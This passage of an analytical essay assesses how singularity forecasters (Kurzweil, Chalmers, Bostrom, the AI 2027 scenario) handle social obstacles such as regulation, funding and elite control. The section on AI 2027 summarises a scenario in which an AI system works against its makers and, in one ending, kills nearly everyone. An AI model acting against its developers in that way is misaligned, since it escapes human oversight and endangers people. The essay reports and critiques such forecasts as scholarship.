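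There is also some evidence that a few people could keep control of a singularity, but less that they could keep others from using it. Companies withhold the training code for most leading models and decide who may use the closed ones, but they let ordinary people use many of these models cheaply or for free. A similar division could last through a singularity, with a few people deciding how the technology develops and billions using it.

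A small group could still prevent a singularity if all its members decided to stop, or if a government forced them to. But the companies' pauses in 2026 delayed their work by weeks or months. A joint halt that lasted for decades, under different executives and governments, would be good evidence that concentrated control can prevent a singularity.

A singularity might also not happen if neural networks stopped improving after researchers had abandoned all other approaches. The signs would be years of rising spending with little progress, and no other method ready to replace neural networks. Even then, this seems more likely to delay a singularity than prevent it, because university researchers could return to older ideas, as they once did with deep learning.

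The case that concentration confines or redirects a singularity would be weaker if models that anyone can download kept up with the best closed ones, and ordinary people could afford to run and modify them. The leading companies would then have much less control over who takes part.

The bias towards machines could also disappear quickly, because few people would have to change their minds. If the four largest technology companies spend $360 billion a year on AI, moving 1 per cent of that spending to brain interfaces would provide $3.6 billion a year, more than twice what investors put into the whole field in 2026.

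## How far futurist writers have answered

Writers who forecast a singularity nearly always discuss whether governments could stop it. They pay less attention to whether people are too different from one another, whether scientists work together, and who pays for the research. Ray Kurzweil collected his critics' objections and replied to them one at a time.

### Kurzweil's chapter of replies

Kurzweil answers his critics under fourteen headings in the last full chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Most are technical or philosophical, such as whether software is improving as fast as hardware. Only the headings on the divide between rich and poor and on government regulation are plainly social, and the latter includes a subsection on slow institutions. These passages take up about 12,500 of the chapter's roughly 150,000 characters, or 8 per cent. The section on whether a computer can be conscious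 is more than twice that length.

A third heading, "lock-in", is partly social. Jaron Lanier and other critics argue that industries such as transport keep old technologies because they have invested so much in the systems that support them. Kurzweil replies that the internet also needs expensive infrastructure and still changes quickly. This is a good answer for information technologies, but implants also need hospitals, medical regulators and insurers, which change about as slowly as railways. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to turn slow industries into information technologies too, so his reply depends on a second forecast.

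He has no heading for fragmented research, corporate funding, military funding or control by a few people, though earlier chapters touch on some of these. In a section called "The Singularity as Economic Imperative", he argues that market competition drives technology forward, and in another he describes smaller and more automated weapons. He explains how money and war advance technology, but he doesn't address the critics' question of whether companies and armies will pay for something other than a singularity.

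Kurzweil replies briefly to the objection that people's values differ. He writes that some people still want to live as people did in the seventh century, but that this does not stop early adopters from setting new customs. The reply is sound for the merger itself, which doesn't need everyone to take part. It is less helpful for his plan to keep AI safe by spreading good values through society, which he recommends "despite an apparent lack of consensus on what those values should be".

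His evidence on wealth is mostly about incomes. He cites World Bank figures for 2004, when developing economies grew by over 6 per cent and the world economy by 4 per cent, and an economist's finding that eight measures of global inequality had fallen over 25 years. The data are real but show slow change. If the two growth rates continued for twenty years, developing economies would grow about 46 per cent relative to the world economy. A technology that doubles in power every year improves about a millionfold in that time, so rising incomes alone would not let poor people keep up with it.

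Kurzweil also seems to hold two views of regulation. In his replies, he writes that it has had no measurable effect on the trends he describes, but one chapter earlier he asks governments to streamline the rules for genetic and medical technologies because they "significantly delay the needed defenses" against engineered diseases. Both claims could be true if regulation slows medicine but not computing. Even then, the merger needs medicine, so the delay would affect his own forecast.

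In the same chapter, he writes that once people have software running in their bodies and brains, governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. This could put people off merging, since someone who would accept a safe, cheap implant might well refuse one that the police could read. He admits that governments could abuse this power and calls for a middle road, but he doesn't explain how to find one.

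In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil answers objections about wealth more fully than he did in 2005. The book has a chapter on jobs and another with many charts on poverty, literacy and violence, and it discusses how welfare spending might support people whose work disappears. But none of its eight chapters is about who funds or controls the research, and he still expects nanobots to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

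### Chalmers's "defeaters"

Thorstad names David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom as philosophers who have defended the singularity hypothesis at length. In 2010 Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into explicit steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

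1. People will build AI before long, unless something stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, unless something stops it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, on the same condition.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers attaches the exception "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is something that stops people or machines from doing what they can do. Chalmers reasons that anyone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably good circumstances, so there are two kinds of defeater. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, when nobody wants to take the next step, and active prevention, when somebody stops those who do. He thinks motivation is likely to be a bigger obstacle than ability.

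Most of the social objections fit this scheme. Public distaste counts as disinclination, a ban as active prevention, and a lack of funding as a shortage of resources that may come from a lack of motivation. Control by a few people fits less well, because it would stop a singularity only if those people didn't want one.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticised the argument after hearing Chalmers present it in a talk. In an essay on the website of IEET, a think-tank sympathetic to transhumanism, he glossed the clause as "absent anything that may get in the way". He also complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but the first complaint still has some merit. A forecast that holds unless something prevents it is useful only if the forecaster also estimates how likely prevention is. If each of the first three steps had an 80 per cent chance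 of escaping defeaters, the chance that all three would escape would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Chalmers gives no figures for the separate steps.

His long timescale does make social obstacles less of a problem. By "before long" he means within centuries, so a ban has to last centuries to defeat his argument. A worldwide ban with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting one century and a 12 per cent chance of lasting two. A forecaster who gives a date of 2045 can't use this defence, because a ban would only have to last two decades to defeat the forecast.

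Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the danger. They thought it would not, since prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power created AI first. Their answer repeats the argument from competition. They had some knowledge of military thinking, but one conversation is weak evidence of what a government would do.

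Chalmers also recognizes that after people build the first superhuman machines, those machines might not be motivated to build successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way. A defender can reply that a single machine motivated to build a better one is enough. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first, but if it comes later, the earlier machines might be able to stop it.

All this concerns the machine route. He discusses merging later in his paper, as a way for people to keep up once superhuman machines exist. If everyone refused a brain implant, people would have less chance of keeping up, but this would not prevent the singularity.

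### "Speed bumps" and races

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked for an institute that studied the dangers of AI, took up Chalmers's idea in a 2012 chapter called *Intelligence Explosion*. They treat social obstacles as "speed bumps", which implies delay. One is societal collapse. Another is disinclination, including active prevention, and they suggest that a stable worldwide dictatorship might be able to hold science back. A third is that each new discovery may take more effort than the last, a worry about the burden of knowledge that the studies of inventors and patents support.

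They contrast these obstacles with forces that could speed AI up. Employers will want machines that are cheaper and more reliable than workers, and governments and companies will want to build AI first because it could make a small group more powerful than a superpower. The list is sensible, but they don't weigh the two sides against each other or estimate how much the obstacles might slow AI down.

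Their chapter appeared in a volume that Eden co-edited. The editors invited known critics to write a short rebuttal to each essay, which gave sceptics a good opportunity to raise social objections. When Eden later described the critics' part of the book, he singled out a physicist's argument from the flow of energy and the charge that the singularity is a religious idea. Neither is about wealth, law or funding. Futurists have neglected some of the social objections partly because their best-known opponents raised other ones.

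Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) goes further than the earlier works, and on brain implants Bostrom agrees with the critics of the merger. He doubts that healthy people will want implants soon, because surgery is risky and devices outside the body offer most of the benefits. He also argues that a faster connection would not help the brain make sense of information more quickly, which is the real bottleneck, since the eye already sends it an enormous amount.

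He takes differences between people most seriously when he discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. He compares what would happen if about 0.25 per cent, 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of parents did it. At 0.25 per cent, he expects the public controversy to matter more than the direct effects. At 10 per cent, he expects an elite to gain an advantage. Critics of the merger have rarely been this specific about how many people must take part, and Kurzweil has not been either.

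Bostrom also uses historical data on how long a leader stays ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If gaps like these are typical, whether one group ends up in control depends on how fast AI improves. A four-month lead is decisive if a system goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, but several rivals will be close behind if that takes ten years. A lead in AI could last longer than these historical leads, because AI could help to design its successors, which bombs and rockets did not do.

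More recent work treats slow institutions as a problem to prepare for. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. It also recommends starting early on the design of institutions, including rules on the rights of digital beings and on property in space. Kurzweil's critics had expected slow institutions to hold technology back, but on this view slow government makes a singularity more dangerous, because the explosion arrives anyway and officials are not ready for it.

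### Does "AI 2027" do better on politics?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published in April 2025. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and asked more than a hundred people for comments. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up AI research. China brings its own researchers together and steals one of OpenBrain's models.

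The ending of *AI 2027* depends on a political decision. In October 2027, someone leaks a memo to the press saying that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. After a public outcry, a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose whether to continue the AI race or slow down. In one ending they continue, and AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down, regain control of their systems and end up with enormous power.

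"AI 2027" improves on "absent defeaters" because it names the people who could stop the process, says what each of them fears and shows how a different decision changes the outcome. It also describes practical friction, such as the Pentagon's procurement rules, which slow its use of OpenBrain's help even though it wants that help. Readers can disagree with a particular step, which is hard to do with a general claim about economic forces.

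The scenario's politics are still narrow. Thousands of people protest in Washington and polls show that the public dislikes OpenBrain, but legislators, courts and voters do little to change events. Jedlička's complaint that other recent scenarios underrate effective resistance partly applies here. The leak changes what officials consider, but a few people still make the decision. One possible reply is that events move too fast for Congress. That could be right if AI research speeds up as much as it does in the scenario, but quite wrong if it takes several years longer.

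In the scenario, the public learns about the danger from a leak. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several accidents themselves, and many of the industry's employees publicly asked for ways to slow down, so people inside the companies acted earlier and more openly than in the scenario. It is too soon to judge the rest. The scenario's path to superintelligence doesn't involve brain implants, so it doesn't address whether people will agree to merge with machines.

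### Six works compared

A simple scale makes these works easier to compare. A work gets "absent" if it doesn't raise the matter, "mentioned" if it names it without giving a reason to expect one outcome or another, "argued" if it gives such a reason, and "tested" if it also checks that reason against data that could have contradicted it. The grades measure how thoroughly each author deals with the matter, not whether the author is right.

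| Work | Differences between people | Regulation | Fragmented research | Corporate funding | Military funding | Elite control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | mentioned | argued | absent | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | tested | argued | argued | argued | mentioned | argued |
| Chalmers, 2010 | absent | argued | absent | absent | argued | absent |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | absent | mentioned | argued | argued | argued | mentioned |
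| Bostrom, 2014 | argued | argued | argued | argued | argued | tested |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | mentioned | argued | mentioned | argued | argued | argued |

Some of the grades are debatable. Kurzweil gets "tested" for his data on prices and incomes, though he has no comparable data on what people want. His grade for fragmented research is based on his comparison of research projects to molecules in a gas. Bostrom's grade on the same objection is for dividing the copying of a brain onto a computer into separate technologies and asking what each one requires.

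The entries under regulation vary least, probably because writers can readily answer that objection with the argument from competition. Most of the entries under military funding rest on the same argument. The authors show why an army would want powerful AI, but none compares military budgets to see whether armies are spending money on it. They also say little about whether investment in AI leaves less for the merger. Five of the six works are mainly about machines, so their authors had no particular reason to address that question.

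Shababi (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect of Technology*, names too little investment, regulatory barriers and political instability among the things that could delay a singularity, but this longer list of obstacles is not necessarily a better answer. His theme is that small changes in a complex system can have large and unpredictable effects. If so, it is hard to say whether a failed grant or a new law would delay the singularity by a month or a century.

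### What experts said about funding and control

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked AI researchers about money and control. Their 2011 article *How long until human-level AI?* reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones, including passing the Turing test and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, both with existing funding and with a massive increase.

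Most of these experts expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed strongly about the dates and even about the order of the milestones. They doubted that a massive funding increase would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches, which would have reassured anyone worried about a lack of corporate money. They now look wrong about funding, because companies have since put huge sums into one approach, large neural networks, and it has produced most of the progress.

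The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four people put the risk above 60 per cent for all three builders. Only four gave all three the same figure, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was most dangerous. With only 21 people, one person's answer moves a result by almost five percentage points. People who attend a conference on general AI are also more likely than other researchers to think general AI is possible.

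Woody Evans's *Singularity Warfare* (2007) comes closest to measuring military attitudes to transhumanism. Evans searched military publications for transhumanist themes and concluded that the armed forces knew more about these ideas than an earlier study had suggested, although they sometimes used different words for them. His finding and the later British and German study both support the view that military planners take human enhancement seriously. But counting themes in articles measures only interest, which may not lead to funding.

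### Critics within futures studies

Some of the strongest complaints come from professional futurists. One of them, the Australian Richard Slaughter, wrote a series of five papers reassessing the information technology revolution. The first described a growing conflict between commercial interests and wider human ones. Later papers examined the Internet of Things, driverless cars, Facebook and Google. The last, *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* (Slaughter, 2024), turns to ChatGPT.

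Slaughter argues that Silicon Valley follows a "playbook" in which a company launches a disruptive product without asking anyone's permission, people come to rely on it, and by the time lawyers and politicians react it is too late. His example is Google's Street View, which was in wide use before privacy lawsuits could challenge it. He thinks OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT, and that the American government failed in its duty of care. He adds that the industry's strong links to the security and military sectors help sustain an illusion of progress.

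He also explains why governments were so unprepared. In the late twentieth century, several had bodies to study the effects of new technology, such as the US Office of Technology Assessment and Australia's Commission for the Future. Free-market politicians came to see such bodies as unnecessary, and Congress closed the American one in 1995. If he is right, weak regulation results from political choices, and different choices could reverse it. That counts against Kurzweil's belief that economic forces will always win.

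Most of Slaughter's examples show companies getting what they wanted, although he writes that the rise of Silicon Valley "was never inevitable". He says, for instance, that the 2023 call for a moratorium on large AI experiments did nothing to slow research or investment. His history is therefore better evidence that companies can steer technology against the public interest than that the public can stop them. It supports the worry about who controls a singularity more than the claim that there won't be one.

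Horner makes a more radical attack in *Googling the Future*. He notes that Kurzweil writes that things "will" happen and rarely that they "may". Horner compares this with older theories in which history follows laws, such as Karl Marx's, and argues that this thinking devalues people's ability to choose. He also thinks Kurzweil has mistaken a temporary trend for a permanent principle, and he calls social and technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent".

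The complaint about "will" is fair, because a forecaster who leaves out human choice has no reason to study what people might choose. But the reasoning behind the charge of fraud undermines the confidence of Kurzweil's opponents as much as his own. If Horner's scepticism is right and nobody can forecast society decades ahead, critics can't know that people will still refuse implants in 2045 or that investors will still prefer AI.

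### Who benefits from scepticism?

Critics often ask who gains from talk of a singularity, and in 2018 Seth Baum, who co-wrote the 2011 survey, asked who gains from dismissing it. His article *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* is one of eighteen papers that Logan and Braga (2020) collected in *AI and the Singularity*, alongside their own editorial. Judging by the titles, only two of the eighteen are mainly about politics or public misinformation, and Baum wrote both.

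Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, but he warned that large companies could have a strong profit motive to play down the danger to avoid regulation. He compared this with tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming, where companies paid to spread doubt. He expected the tactic to work well with superintelligence because the subject is so uncertain and companies could easily find real sceptics to quote.

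Slaughter tells a similar story about the oil company Exxon, whose researchers built some of the earliest climate models. The models showed the damage that burning fossil fuels would do, and the company closed the research division. The comparison with AI is imperfect because climate scientists had measurements that companies could misrepresent. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so a company could deny the danger without hiding anything.

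Eden describes an early case of the hostility Baum had in mind, in which an American think-tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for expressing concern about AI. This shows how critics can make a technical worry look disreputable without answering it, but it is not evidence that a company paid for the insult.

So far the largest AI companies have behaved less uniformly than Baum's comparison with tobacco suggests. Amodei warns about powerful AI while his company sells it, and Gebru and Torres suspect that such warnings help companies too, by making their products seem important. A company could even tell investors that superintelligence is near and legislators that it is too remote to regulate.
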